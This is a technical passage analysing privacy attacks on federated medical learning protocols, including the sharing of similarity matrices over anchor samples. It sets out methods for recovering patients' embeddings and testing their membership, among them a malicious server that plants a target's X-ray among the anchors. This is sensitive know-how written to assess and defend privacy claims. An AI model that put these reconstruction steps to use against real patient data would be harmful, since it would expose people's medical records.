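An attacker could get known records from an insider or by planting them, and any patient of the hospital knows at least their own. In some systems the protocol itself supplies them. Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues (2026) analyse such a system in *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning*. Every participant applies its own secret rotation and shift to its private records and to a synthetic set of anchors that all participants share. The analyst who combines the uploads never sees the original anchors. But if one participant discloses them, the analyst can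 compute the other participants' rotations and recover their records exactly, provided the anchors vary in all d directions. Adding noise to the private records doesn't make the rotations any harder to recover, so Nosaka and colleagues add noise to the transformed anchors, which makes the recovery inexact.

The attacker may not know which row belongs to which known record. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, match known records to rows using only their lengths and mutual distances. On a dataset of 18,668 letter images, each described by 16 features, their algorithm matched nearly all the known records in under 45 seconds on a laptop.

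They also studied attackers with fewer than d known records. The system then determines only the part of x that lies in the span of the known embeddings. The diagonal of the matrix gives the length of the remaining part, but not its direction. With d − 1 independent known records there are two candidates for x, and with fewer there are infinitely many. If an unknown record lies close to the span, all the candidates are close to the true x.

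With four known letter records out of 18,668, the attacker could recover the most exposed of the others to within 7% of its length with a probability above 0.8. The attacker can identify this record from the released data. A typical record would be safer. On synthetic data with 100 features, the chance of recovering the most exposed record to within 15% jumped from near 0 to near 1 at around 60 known records.

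For an encoder with 512 features of equal variance, the embeddings of 256 known patients would determine, on average, only half of the squared length of another patient's embedding. If all the embeddings lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 linearly independent known embeddings would determine every other embedding exactly.

### Attackers who know the distribution

An attacker who knows none of the private records may still have similar ones, such as public X-rays, and can run them through the same encoder. Turgay and colleagues illustrate the idea with the ages of five people. The largest distance identifies the youngest and the oldest, but not which is which. If the attacker knows that more than half the population is under 40, the arrangement with most people near the young end is more plausible. The attacker then shifts all the ages by the same amount until they best fit national statistics,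 to find the actual values.

With several features, Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They compute the principal directions of the rotated records and of a reference sample from the same population. A rotation turns these directions but leaves the variance along each one unchanged.
2. They pair the directions by variance and turn the rotated records so that the pairs line up.
3. Each direction can still point either way, which leaves 2^d mirror images. They choose the one whose distribution best matches the reference sample.

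Trying every mirror image took about 35 hours for 5,250 records with 12 features. Turgay and colleagues instead settle one direction at a time, which is much faster but less precise. On census records with four features (age, years of education, sex and weekly working hours), they recovered the data with an error of 2% to 3% of the largest possible distance. Their reference sample of 5,000 people included none of the attacked records.

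The attack fails when several directions have nearly the same variance, because the attacker then can't pair them reliably. A perfectly round distribution reveals nothing about the rotation. In these tests, the attack recovered data with at most five features, which doesn't establish that it would recover all 512 coordinates of an embedding. An attacker would probably do best on the few directions with the most variance and worst on the many with little variance. A reference sample from a different scanner would add error.

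### Leakage without any known member

An attacker without an encoder can still learn other things from the matrix. The number of rows is the number of records. Two identical scans have a cosine of 1, and two scans of the same patient may come close. Liu and colleagues note that k-means clustering gives exactly the same groups on rotated data as on the original. If the encoder separates diseases well, the group sizes therefore approximate the class counts, although the attacker may have to guess which disease each group represents. A patient with low similarity to everyone else stands out as unusual. If a hospital sends the matrix again after admitting a patient, and its encoder has not changed, the new row shows which earlier patients the new one resembles.

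Such information can also help to identify people. In *A graph theoretic linkage attack on microdata in a metric space*, Kroll (2015) warns of this risk when researchers publish distances between records alongside the records' other data.

An attacker who has the encoder can also test membership. If the matrix contains inner products rather than cosines, its diagonal lists the squared length of every patient's embedding. The attacker embeds a candidate X-ray and looks for that embedding's squared length on the diagonal. If the hospital has 1,000 records and the lengths are spread evenly over a million distinguishable values, a non-member would match some entry by accident only about 0.1% of the time.

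A cosine matrix has no such diagonal, but the attacker can test several candidates together. Three candidates have three cosines among them, and if all three are members, those cosines appear in the matrix where their rows and columns meet. There are about a billion ways to assign three candidates to 1,000 rows. If the cosines were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the matrix gave six decimals, the chance of any assignment fitting by accident would be about one in a billion. Rounding to two decimals would produce about a thousand accidental fits, but with five candidates the attacker would again expect almost none. Real cosines often bunch together, so the attacker may need more candidates. The attacker must also reproduce the hospital's image processing closely.

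Rounding may help even less against attacks that use the relationships between distances instead of their exact values. *Known sample attacks on relation preserving data transformations* (Kaplan, Gürsoy and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack. With 4 to 10 known records, the attack retrieved unknown records with more than 95% precision, and simple noise lowered the precision by only 10%.

### Private samples described by public anchors

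A node might leave out the similarities between patients and send only each patient's cosine similarities to public anchor samples. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, call such a list a relative representation. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all the embeddings leaves it unchanged, as it does an anchor similarity matrix. Unlike that matrix, a relative representation describes a private record.

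The equation Kx = g applies again, with the public anchors as the known records. An attacker who has the encoder can embed the anchors and fill in K. With d independent anchors, the solution gives the direction of every private embedding, so the unknown rotation no longer provides any protection.

Maiorca and colleagues use this inversion to move embeddings between models. They compute an embedding's cosines with the anchors, then solve for an embedding in the space of the same encoder or a different one. For English sentences in a single encoder, the recovered embedding had an average cosine of 0.97 with the original. Embeddings of two different English sentences already had an average cosine of 0.93, so 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds. They also found that similar anchors make the solution unstable, and that a few well-separated anchors often work better than many similar ones.

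An attacker without the node's encoder can embed the anchors with another encoder and solve the same equation to approximate the private sample's embedding in that encoder. Maiorca and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on one encoder's embeddings could classify embeddings translated from another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92%, compared with 95% for embeddings from the classifier's own encoder and 11% for untranslated embeddings. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the corresponding figures were 62%, 82% and 1%. An attacker could therefore probably infer many diagnoses from relative representations without the hospital's model.

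The anchors in these experiments came from the training data of the same datasets, so public X-rays from elsewhere might work less well. However, according to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the two encoders can use corresponding samples, such as translations, instead of identical anchors.

*Free Lunch for Privacy Preserving Distributed Graph Learning* (2023) proposes using fewer than d anchors and argues that this guarantees privacy because an attacker can't recover a record's features exactly. But an attacker may not need exact recovery. The similarities to these anchors still determine part of the embedding, and an attacker who has the encoder and a candidate record can compute the candidate's similarities to the anchors and check whether they match any list the node sent.

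Using many more anchors than features creates a different problem if the node relies on noise, because an attacker can remove much of it. With 512 features, a list of 5,000 similarities depends on only 512 unknown numbers. If the node adds independent noise of equal size to each similarity, an attacker who knows the anchors' embeddings can discard the part of the noisy list that no embedding could have produced, which removes about 90% of the squared noise. *ScoreShield* (2026), which designs noise for releasing one person's similarities to everyone in a database, includes such an attacker in its threat model.

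### What the lost rotation is worth

A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, or 130,816 when d = 512, regardless of the number of patients. The embeddings of 5,000 patients contain 2.56 million numbers, so a matrix of their inner products leaves only about 5% of them undetermined.

A small node's similarity matrix omits much more of the information in its embeddings. Thirty embeddings contain 15,360 numbers, but their similarity matrix has only 465 distinct entries. If the features have equal variance, even an attacker who knew the embeddings of 29 of the patients could recover only a component of the last embedding that accounts for about 6% of its squared length on average. By contrast, the second-moment matrix exposes the subspace spanned by the members' embeddings exactly when a node has fewer records than features.

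The rotation mainly hinders reconstruction. An attacker who recovers an embedding in rotated coordinates must find the rotation before comparing the embedding with the encoder's output for a guessed image. Nosaka and colleagues, who face the same ambiguity when they align the participants' uploads, write that it is "not a privacy guarantee", because additional information can resolve it. Here that information could come from d independent known patients or, less reliably, a good reference sample. The skewness that Turazza and colleagues measured in real embeddings may help distinguish the mirror images, since a skewed distribution looks different when reflected.

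The rotation offers no protection against membership tests or searches for duplicates, clusters or outliers, because these depend only on lengths and angles. A hospital with thousands of records should therefore treat sending this matrix as nearly equivalent to sending the embeddings.

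## The proposal to share similarity matrices of public anchor samples

Eklund's proposal still uses a similarity matrix, but computes it from public anchor samples instead of private patients. The attacks that solve for a patient's row therefore don't apply, and any leak has to come through the model.

The hospitals have no patients in common. They train one transformer, a network that processes sequences of vectors called tokens, to handle images, text, genetic data and tables.

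### How the protocol works

The federation first agrees on B public anchors. An anchor image and an anchor text need not come from the same patient, only from patients with the same disease. If public data lack one of the four kinds, Eklund would generate synthetic anchors. The anchors can't replace the private data, because public medical datasets often have fewer than 1,000 samples and lean towards textbook cases. Node k then does the following:

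1. A frozen, pretrained tokenizer φ turns each input into tokens. The proposal names DINOv3 for images, DNABERT for genetic data, TabPFN for tables and Llama for text.
2. An adapter Wₖ, a matrix that the node trains and never sends, projects the tokens to the length that the transformer expects.
3. The shared transformer f, which starts from a pretrained vision-language model, processes the projected tokens. Pooling its output over the tokens gives one embedding per input.
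4. The node does this for every anchor aᵢ, which gives zᵢ = Pool(f(Wₖ φ(aᵢ))), and uploads the B-by-B matrix G⁽ᵏ⁾ with entries cos(zᵢ, zⱼ).
5. The server averages the K nodes' matrices into a consensus matrix Ḡ = (G⁽¹⁾ + … + G⁽ᴷ⁾)/K and sends it to every node.
6. The node trains its adapter and a low-rank update to the transformer on its private records, minimising

   task loss + λ · (1 − CKA(G⁽ᵏ⁾, Ḡ)), where CKA(X, Y) = tr(XYᵀ) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖).

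7. The node uploads the low-rank update, and the server averages the updates into a new shared transformer.

In step 6, tr(XYᵀ) is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries. This formula omits the centring that gives CKA its name. *Architecture Agnostic Federated Learning for Neural Networks* centres each matrix by multiplying it on both sides by H = I − 11ᵀ/B. The omission matters when all the cosines are high. Suppose two nodes compare the same three anchors. At the first node, anchors 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.9 and the other two pairs have 0.8. At the second, anchors 1 and 3 have a cosine of 0.9 and the other two pairs have 0.8. The most similar pair differs between the nodes, but their score is 0.997 without centring, compared with 0.79 with it.

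The formula also gives a perfect score to nodes that map every anchor to the same point, because all their cosines are then 1. Eklund reports that standard CKA led to "severe representation collapse" on imbalanced clinical data and attributes this to CKA aligning all samples uniformly. The formula's lack of centring may also have contributed to the collapse.

The remedy in the proposal is **supervised exponential CKA**, which replaces each node's matrix with

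G̃⁽ᵏ⁾ = exp(G⁽ᵏ⁾/τ) ⊙ M,

where τ is a temperature, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and M has a 1 where two anchors share a disease and a 0 elsewhere. Take the three public X-rays from the first section, with cosines of 0.71, 0 and 0.71, and suppose the first two show pneumonia and the third is healthy. With τ = 0.5, the rows become (7.4, 4.1, 0), (4.1, 7.4, 0) and (0, 0, 7.4). The exponential exaggerates differences between high cosines, which is meant to strengthen the training signal from a rare disease.

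Eklund says this variant also penalises overlap between diseases, but the printed formula does not. It multiplies the second cosine, 0.71 between a pneumonia X-ray and the healthy one, by zero, so changing that cosine does not affect the loss. As for privacy, the mask removes some of the information, but the exponential removes none, because anyone who knows τ can recover the remaining cosines by taking logarithms.

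### Earlier methods that train with CKA or share anchor similarities

At least three federated methods used CKA as a training objective before Eklund did. Eklund nevertheless presents this use as unique, saying that earlier work used CKA only to analyse finished models.

*Compare Where It Matters* (Son, Kim and Chung, 2021) has each node use CKA on private training samples to compare its current model with the global model and with its own previous model. The loss rewards similarity to the global model relative to similarity to the previous model, and it applies only to the first two layers that naturally develop alike. On CIFAR-10 images split fairly evenly over ten nodes, the method reached 67.9% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for federated averaging and 66.7% when a plain cosine between the outputs replaced CKA. The similarity matrices stay on the node, which uploads only weights. This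 method is also called FedCKA but is separate from the 2026 *FedCKA*.

*Architecture Agnostic Federated Learning for Neural Networks* is closer to the new proposal. Its server averages the nodes' similarity matrices, which are computed on 5,000 unlabelled samples, and each node adds a CKA penalty for deviating from the average. But the nodes upload their full weights and the server computes the matrices itself, so using the matrices does not keep any information from the server.

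In a follow-up, *Federated Self-supervised Learning for Heterogeneous Clients*, Makhija, Ho and Ghosh (2022) kept the weights on the nodes and had each node send its embeddings of the public samples instead. Their final loss uses other nodes' embeddings only to compute an average of similarity matrices, so the nodes could have sent the matrices and trained towards the same target. The embeddings therefore disclose more than the training needs, which supports part of Eklund's case.

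Some methods also shared the matrices themselves before 2026. *Towards Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes FLESD, in which nodes compute cosine matrices on a public dataset. The server applies the same exponential, with τ = 0.1, averages the results, and trains a global encoder to reproduce the similarities. In *Generalizable Heterogeneous Federated Cross-Correlation and Instance Similarity Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), each public image's similarities to the rest of its batch are turned into a probability distribution, which the nodes learn to match. The nodes also share class scores for the public images.

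### What the privacy claim says

*Federated learning for unpaired multimodal data through a homogeneous transformer model* (Eklund, 2026) used its strongest wording in the abstract of its first version, posted on 25 January 2026. The abstract claimed a "mathematically superior privacy guarantee compared to prototype sharing" on the grounds that nodes never transmit private samples. It also said that sharing raw feature embeddings "violates data sovereignty" and that the paper established a "mathematical backbone" for such models.

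The current version, from November 2026, has a shorter title and omits the phrase about a superior guarantee. It describes the work as a proposal and reports a preliminary test, whereas the January abstract mentions no experiment. A table comparing the proposal with earlier methods still ranks the signals. It marks the embeddings of Yu and colleagues and the prototypes of another multimodal method as "leaky", and the proposal's Gram matrices as "private".

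The text gives two reasons for the last label. First, averaging the matrices at the server is "not a privacy problem as the anchor dataset is public". Second, raw embeddings of the anchors would expose a node's feature space to model extraction, but the matrix contains only scalar similarities. Eklund says this prevents the server from reverse-engineering the private model parameters.

Only the first reason directly concerns patients, and its conclusion doesn't follow. Using public inputs doesn't make the outputs of a model trained on private data public. The second reason is about keeping the model secret, which matters to patients only indirectly, because an attacker who has the model can run further tests on it.

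A mathematical guarantee would require a theorem limiting what the server can infer, but the current version contains neither such a theorem nor a differential privacy bound. It also reports no attacks, successful or failed. The protocol adds no noise to the matrix, so an (ε, δ) guarantee would require a further mechanism. Shi and colleagues provide no better support for their own method. They rate its leakage risk as "Low" and that of federated averaging as "High", arguing that inference on public data raises no privacy concerns, but they don't test either rating.

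### The preliminary test

The proposal's only experiment concerns alignment. Eklund used records from 1,073 patients with a fractured femur, of whom 85% had normal fractures and 15% had atypical ones. Each patient had X-ray images and 45 clinical variables. A frozen ResNet18 turned the images into 512 features, and a small network trained on 200 of the patients turned the clinical variables into 16 features. Another 400 patients served as anchors for training two adapters, which projected the images and the clinical data into a common space. Eklund used 200 more patients to decide when to stop training and the remaining 273 for evaluation.

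The measure was the **silhouette score**. If a is a sample's average distance to others in its class and b is its average distance to the other class, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. The score approaches 1 when the classes form tight, separate clusters and falls below 0 when samples lie closer to the wrong class. Supervised exponential CKA had a higher average score than the other CKA variants and InfoNCE, a common loss that pulls paired samples together, across 400 combinations of learning rate, dimension, weight decay and temperature.

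This suggests the loss can separate the two fracture types without careful tuning. An average over all settings doesn't show which loss would do better if each had its best settings, and a silhouette score doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy. Supervised CKA also uses disease labels, which standard InfoNCE doesn't. Since the printed formula ignores cosines between diseases, the separation must have arisen indirectly, or the experiment used a somewhat different formula.

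The test also differs from the proposed use. The image and clinical data were paired, and the anchors were 400 real patients from the same dataset, not a public collection from elsewhere. The adapters learned only from the anchors, so there was no separate private training set whose leakage anyone could measure. The test used neither federation nor a shared transformer. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the "private" label.

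### What the data processing inequality establishes

The data processing inequality gives a better argument for sharing the matrix than the ones in the proposal. A client trains a model on private records, uses the model to embed the public anchors, and computes the cosines from those embeddings. Each step uses only the previous step's output and public information, so the cosines reveal no more about the records than the anchor embeddings do, and the embeddings reveal no more than the model does.

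That is a sound reason to send the matrix instead of the embeddings of the same anchors. However, the matrix could still leak a lot, because a model can reveal a great deal about its training records. The argument also doesn't establish whether an anchor matrix leaks more or less than a prototype of private records, because a server can't in general compute either one from the other.

A small example shows how a private record can affect the matrix. Suppose there is no transformer, each input has a single token with two features, and the adapter W is the identity matrix. Two anchors have tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. The node takes one training step on one patient with token x. This changes W to W − ηgxᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the patient's embedding. The embedding of anchor a therefore moves by −η(x·a)g. Every anchor's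 embedding moves along g, by an amount proportional to the inner product of its token with the patient's.

If −ηg is (0, 0.2) and the patient's token is (1, 0), the first anchor moves to (1, 0.2), the second doesn't move, and their cosine rises to 0.20. If the patient's first feature is 0.5 instead of 1, the cosine rises to 0.10, and if the feature is 0, the cosine doesn't change. The server receives only the similarity between two public samples, but that similarity now depends on the patient's first feature.

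Real training blurs this signal, because each step moves an anchor's embedding by an average of such terms over a batch of patients, training takes thousands of steps, and the transformer makes the relationship nonlinear. How much information about one patient survives has to be measured, and will depend on how strongly the model overfits. A similarity matrix from a model that has memorised thirty patients could reveal more about each of them than a prototype averaged over 50,000 patients would reveal about any one of those. If a class has only one patient, the prototype probably reveals more than the matrix, since it is that patient's embedding.

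### Comparing signals on the same samples

Prototypes are computed from private samples and the similarity matrix from public ones, so comparing "leaky" prototypes with a "private" matrix changes both the samples and the statistic. If the matrix leaks less, that may be entirely because its samples are public. A fair comparison would test the matrix against embeddings and class averages of the same public anchors.

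The embeddings in Eklund's comparison table, which come from Yu and colleagues, already fit that description. The table lists their method as using a public dataset, yet labels the embeddings "leaky".

The last column below gives the number of distinct values in each message for 200 public anchors, assuming two diseases and 512 features.

| What a node sends | Methods that compute it from private records | Methods that compute it from public samples | Values for 200 public anchors |
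|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | Tan and colleagues | None of the methods above | 1,024 |
| Individual embeddings | None of the methods above | Yu and colleagues; Makhija and colleagues | 102,400 |
| Cosines between samples | None of the methods above | Eklund; Shi and colleagues | 19,900 |

Sharing the cosine matrix reveals less than sharing the embeddings, because the matrix omits their lengths and common rotation. Omitting the rotation matters in this protocol because all nodes start from the same pretrained transformer and the way an anchor moves during training is informative.

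Sharing a matrix of cosine similarities between the anchors has no clear privacy advantage over sharing their class averages. The averages contain about a twentieth as many values. A server can't derive either from the other, so the data processing inequality can't be used to determine which is safer. A node that sent class averages could also argue that no private sample enters the message. But nodes would lose flexibility, since averages can only be compared if the models share a coordinate system.

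The matrix can also be larger than the embeddings. For B samples with d-number embeddings, the matrix has B(B − 1)/2 distinct cosines and the embeddings have B × d values, so the matrix is smaller only when B is less than 2d + 1. Shi and colleagues calculate the communication cost for 10,000 public samples by assuming that nodes send 512-number embeddings, because these take less space than the matrix. Their "Low" rating would then apply to sending embeddings, which Eklund's table lists as leaky.

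### Whether the server can recover the adapter

The server has every part of a node's model except the adapter. So Eklund's claim that the server can't reverse-engineer the private parameters depends on whether the cosines determine the adapter.

The 200 anchors give 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 cosines a round. If the adapters took inputs of the feature sizes in the preliminary test and output 512 numbers, the adapter for clinical data would have 16 × 512 = 8,192 parameters, fewer than there are cosines. The adapter for images would have 512 × 512 = 262,144 parameters, about thirteen times the number of cosines.

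Counting only indicates whether a solution is plausible. In the simple setting of the test, where the adapter's output is the embedding and there is no transformer, linear algebra settles the question. Suppose the server knows the frozen feature extractor and so has the 16 clinical features aᵢ of each anchor. It can proceed as follows:

1. It factorises the cosine matrix, as in the previous section, and obtains a vector vᵢ of length 1 for each anchor. These are the embeddings' directions, up to one common rotation. Because the adapter takes in only 16 features, 16 coordinates are enough to describe them.
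2. It writes T for the adapter expressed in these 16 rotated coordinates and sᵢ for the unknown length of each embedding. Then T aᵢ = sᵢ vᵢ for every anchor.
3. These equations are linear in the unknowns. There are 200 × 16 = 3,200 equations, with 256 unknowns in T and 200 unknown lengths.

If the anchors are in general position and the adapter preserves all 16 dimensions, the equations determine T up to an overall scale, even with only 17 anchors. The server can then recover the adapter up to a rotation and a scale, so reducing embeddings to scalar similarities doesn't protect the adapter.

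The same calculation fails for the image adapter because there are fewer anchors than input features. The features of 200 anchors span at most 200 of the 512 input directions, so the cosines contain no information about what the adapter does to the others. The server would need 513 anchors.

The full protocol differs in ways that help and hinder the attacker. The adapter would be much larger. With illustrative sizes of 1,024 features per token and 4,096 in the transformer, it would have 4.2 million parameters, about 211 times the number of cosines in a round. Training also changes the adapter between rounds, so the server can't simply combine equations from different rounds.

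However, the adapter acts on every token, and an image usually has many tokens, so a few hundred anchors can cover all the input directions. The protocol also lets clients send a separate matrix for each group of layers. With 1,000 anchors and 24 groups, a round would give the server 12 million cosines, nearly three times the number of unknowns. The transformer responds differently in different directions, which could also determine the rotation that the simpler attack leaves unknown. The server could search for an adapter by trial and error, running the anchors through each guess and comparing the resulting cosines with those it received. Nobody appears to have tried this search, and it might fail because the equations are nonlinear and may be redundant.

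The attacker may not need the exact parameters. In FLESD, the server trains an encoder from the averaged similarities, a cooperative form of model extraction. After one exchange, a linear classifier on this encoder reached 74.4% on CIFAR-10 in one moderately uneven split, compared with 66.5% for nodes training alone. After two exchanges it reached 76.2%, about the same as the 75.2% of federated averaging. The method did worse on ImageNet-100 with very uneven data, at 58.7% against 66.6%. The public samples in these experiments were one node's share of the same dataset, which makes the task easier, and some of the encoder's ability may come from those images rather than from the nodes' matrices. Even so, Shi and colleagues designed the matrices to transfer what the nodes' models had learned, and the matrices transferred enough to train a useful model.

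There seems to be no published attack that recovers private records from anchor similarity matrices. This is weak evidence of safety, since few systems use these matrices and few researchers have had reason to attack them. *Breaching FedMD* (2023) describes the closest attack, which reconstructs private images from nodes' class scores on public data, despite a common belief that sharing only such outputs was safe.

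### What else the nodes send

Even a perfectly safe matrix would not make the protocol private, because the nodes send several other messages.

Each node uploads a low-rank update, a matrix Bₖ trained on its private records. The server multiplies Bₖ by a fixed matrix A that all nodes share to get the change to the transformer's weights. The update's small size reduces communication but does not guarantee privacy, and attacks on such updates exist. Some hospitals may have images and text for the same patients. Eklund expects their updates to contain "exceptionally strong" correlations between the two, which help the federation and may also help an attacker.

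A refinement of the method splits each update into a direction and a magnitude. According to the text, the magnitude often captures local statistics, which "should remain private". But the formula for the new model averages the magnitude vectors vₖ of all nodes, so each node has to upload its vector, or at least contribute it to a sum that the server can read.

**Aggregation weights.** The server gives more weight to nodes whose patients resemble the anchors. For a private record x, the node computes

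u(x) = ½ · (1 − the highest cosine between x and any anchor),

and its weight pₖ is proportional to the sum of 1/u(x) over its records. The text calls the weight a mean, but either version comes directly from private embeddings.

One patient can dominate this number. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients whose highest cosine with an anchor is 0.8. Each has u = 0.1 and contributes 10, for a total of 10,000. A new patient with a highest cosine of 0.9998 has u = 0.0001 and contributes 10,000. That one record doubles the weight if the hospital reports a sum and nearly doubles it if the hospital reports a mean.

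A malicious server that chooses the anchors could exploit this by adding a target's X-ray to the anchor set. If the hospital has the same X-ray and processes it in the same way, the cosine is 1, u is 0, and the weight becomes infinite. Software would have to guard against dividing by zero, for instance by setting a minimum for u, but a very small minimum would still leave a conspicuous jump in the weight. This membership test needs neither the adapter nor a reconstruction. The protocol's other weight, which depends on the CKA between a node's matrix and the consensus, is a less revealing option. The server can calculate it from matrices it already has, so it discloses nothing further.

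Each node also receives information about the others through the consensus matrix Ḡ. In a federation of two, a node can compute the other's matrix exactly as 2Ḡ minus its own. With five hospitals, each can compute only the average of the other four matrices, unless some hospitals collude.

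## Differential privacy and secure aggregation for each kind of shared statistic

The noise a node would have to add to make Eklund's protocol differentially private depends on the sensitivity of its messages, which is how much one patient's record can change them. For a prototype over 500 patients, the sensitivity is small and easy to calculate. For a similarity matrix of public anchors, the only provable limit on the sensitivity comes from the fact that a cosine lies between −1 and 1.

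### The Gaussian mechanism for a prototype

The usual way to release an average privately is the Gaussian mechanism. In the version for prototypes that Wang and colleagues describe as standard, a node does the following:

1. It clips every embedding to a length of at most R, by multiplying z by R/‖z‖ whenever ‖z‖ exceeds R.
2. It averages the clipped embeddings of a class.
3. It adds independent normal noise to each entry of the average.

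The example hospital's two pneumonia patients are at (1, 2) and (3, 2). With R = 2, clipping moves them to (0.89, 1.79) and (1.66, 1.11). This shifts the prototype from (2, 2) to (1.28, 1.45) before the node adds noise.

Replacing one record z in a class of n with z′ moves the average by (z − z′)/n. Two vectors of length at most R are at most 2R apart, so the sensitivity is 2R/n. For the two pneumonia patients, the sensitivity is 2, which is as large as the longest possible prototype. The noise must then hide a change that could turn the prototype into almost any other, so it also hides any useful signal.

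A common formula for the standard deviation of the noise in each entry is

s = sensitivity × √(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

With R = 1, n = 500, ε = 1 and δ = 1/500, s is about 0.015. Over 512 entries, the noise vector has a length of about 0.34, while the true prototype has a length of at most 1. The effect on classification is smaller, because a classifier that multiplies the prototype by a test embedding of length 1 picks up only the noise along that embedding, about 0.015. With 20 patients and the same ε and δ, this noise rises to 0.37, probably more than the difference between many diseases.

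The node must choose R without looking at its own records, or count that choice as a further release. Wang and colleagues explain that a large R leaves the embeddings intact but raises the noise in proportion, while a small R shrinks many embeddings and loses information.

Each round uses up some of the privacy budget. If a node sent the same prototype T times with fresh noise, the server could average the copies and shrink the noise by a factor of √T. To keep the same overall guarantee, the node must therefore make the noise √T times larger in every round. For 100 rounds of a method like FedProto, the noise per entry must be 0.15 instead of 0.015, which makes the noise vector more than three times as long as the longest possible prototype. FedCGS doesn't need this extra noise because each node uploads only once.

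### How much noise each statistic needs

One record adds the matrix zzᵀ, whose Frobenius norm is ‖z‖², to the second-moment matrix. Replacing z with z′ gives a squared change of ‖z‖⁴ + ‖z′‖⁴ − 2(z·z′)², which is at most 2R⁴ when both vectors have norm at most R. The sensitivity is therefore √2·R². Dividing the matrix by n reduces it to √2·R²/n, which falls with n as it does for a prototype. But the matrix has many entries, and each one needs noise.

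Replacing one patient in a similarity matrix over private samples changes that patient's similarity to all n − 1 others, each by up to 2R². The sensitivity is therefore 2R²√(n − 1), which grows with the number of patients. Class counts have a fixed sensitivity of √2, because replacing a patient with one who has a different disease lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1.

The table applies the formula above to each statistic released alone, with R = 1, n = 500, d = 512, ε = 1 and δ = 1/500. The last column gives the largest possible root-mean-square size of an entry.

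| Statistic | Sensitivity | Noise per entry | Typical entry, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| Second-moment matrix divided by n | 0.0028 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Class counts | 1.4 | 5.3 | 500 |
| Similarity matrix, private samples | 45 | 166 | 1 |
| Similarity matrix, 200 public anchors | up to 200 | 743 | 1 |

Noise that leaves a private similarity matrix readable therefore can't meet this guarantee.

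### FedPFT's theorem for a mean and a covariance

In FedPFT, from *Parametric Feature Transfer* (Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues, 2024), each node uploads means and covariances once. The node runs its records through a frozen public encoder and fits one or more Gaussian distributions to the embeddings of each class. The server draws synthetic embeddings from these distributions and trains a classifier on them.

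The privacy theorem covers the case of one Gaussian per class with a full covariance matrix. If every embedding has a length of at most 1, the node adds independent normal noise with standard deviation

(4/(nε)) · √(5 ln(4/δ))

to every entry of the mean and of the covariance. It then replaces the noisy covariance with the nearest matrix that has no negative variances. The result is (ε, δ)-differentially private. In the proof, one record can change the mean by at most 2/n and the covariance by at most 6/n, so it can change the pair by at most √(4 + 36)/n = 2√10/n.

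For n = 500, d = 512, ε = 1 and δ = 1/500, the noise per entry is 0.008 × √(5 × 7.6), or about 0.049. The mean has 512 entries, so its noise has a length of about √512 × 0.049 = 1.1. The covariance has 512² entries, so its noise has a length of about 512 × 0.049 = 25. The true mean and true covariance each have a length of at most 1.

A mean this noisy can still be useful, for the reason given above. The noise does more harm to the covariance, because classifiers use it to tell which directions vary a lot and which vary little. The true variances add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.002 per direction, while the noise alone would give some directions an apparent variance above 1.5. At this ε and δ, a class would need about 126,000 records to bring the noise down to a tenth of the largest possible covariance.

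Beitollahi and colleagues note in their appendix that the node can partly remedy this by releasing the second-moment matrix instead of the covariance. The combined sensitivity then falls from 2√10/n to 2√2/n, and the server can compute the covariance itself. In the example, this would reduce the length of the noise on the matrix from 25 to about 11.

**The choice of δ.** In the experiments, δ is 1/n, where n is the number of records the node has in the class. This gives a weak guarantee. A hospital with 500 patients could pick one at random and publish that patient's embedding in full. Replacing any given patient would change what the hospital publishes with a probability of only 1/500, so this satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/500, even though it always exposes one patient. To exclude such procedures, δ has to be far smaller than 1/n. For a node with one image of a class,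 δ would be 1, and any release would satisfy the definition.

FedPFT adds noise rather than publishing records at random, and the noise protects privacy better than the stated δ suggests because the theorem's formula is conservative. An exact calculation for normal noise shows that the amount prescribed for n = 500 and δ = 1/500 gives ε = 1 with a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

In their private experiments, Beitollahi and colleagues divided two image datasets very unevenly among 50 nodes and set ε = 1. They used a spherical covariance, which has the same variance in every direction, so a single number replaces the 512-by-512 matrix of the full covariance used in the theorem.

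| What the server trains on | CIFAR-100 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|
| Real embeddings, pooled | 73.5% | 95.4% |
| 100 Gaussians per class, no noise | 72.3% | 94.8% |
| One spherical Gaussian per class, no noise | 60.2% | 93.5% |
| One spherical Gaussian per class, with noise | 57.0% | 86.4% |

The noise lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 7 on Caltech101. On CIFAR-100, simplifying the statistics causes most of the gap between the noisy version and the best version without noise.

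These losses are surprisingly small given how few images of each class a node holds. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, an average of 10 per node. Caltech101 has about 60, an average of just over one per node. The split is uneven, so some nodes hold many more. But even a node with ten images of a class, releasing only the mean with δ = 1/10, would have to add noise of about 0.5 to every entry. A classifier for 101 classes seems unlikely to reach 86% if every node did this, so the noise scale in the experiments deserves checking before anyone relies on these figures.

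The theorem also doesn't cover the class counts. The server draws as many synthetic embeddings as the node has records, so the node has to disclose that number, which would need separate noise.

### Why the anchor similarity matrix has no cheap mechanism

A prototype's sensitivity is easy to bound because the node can clip each record's contribution and divide by n. An anchor similarity matrix has no per-record contributions to clip, since private records affect it only through training. There is no general proof that replacing one training record changes a neural network's final weights only a little.

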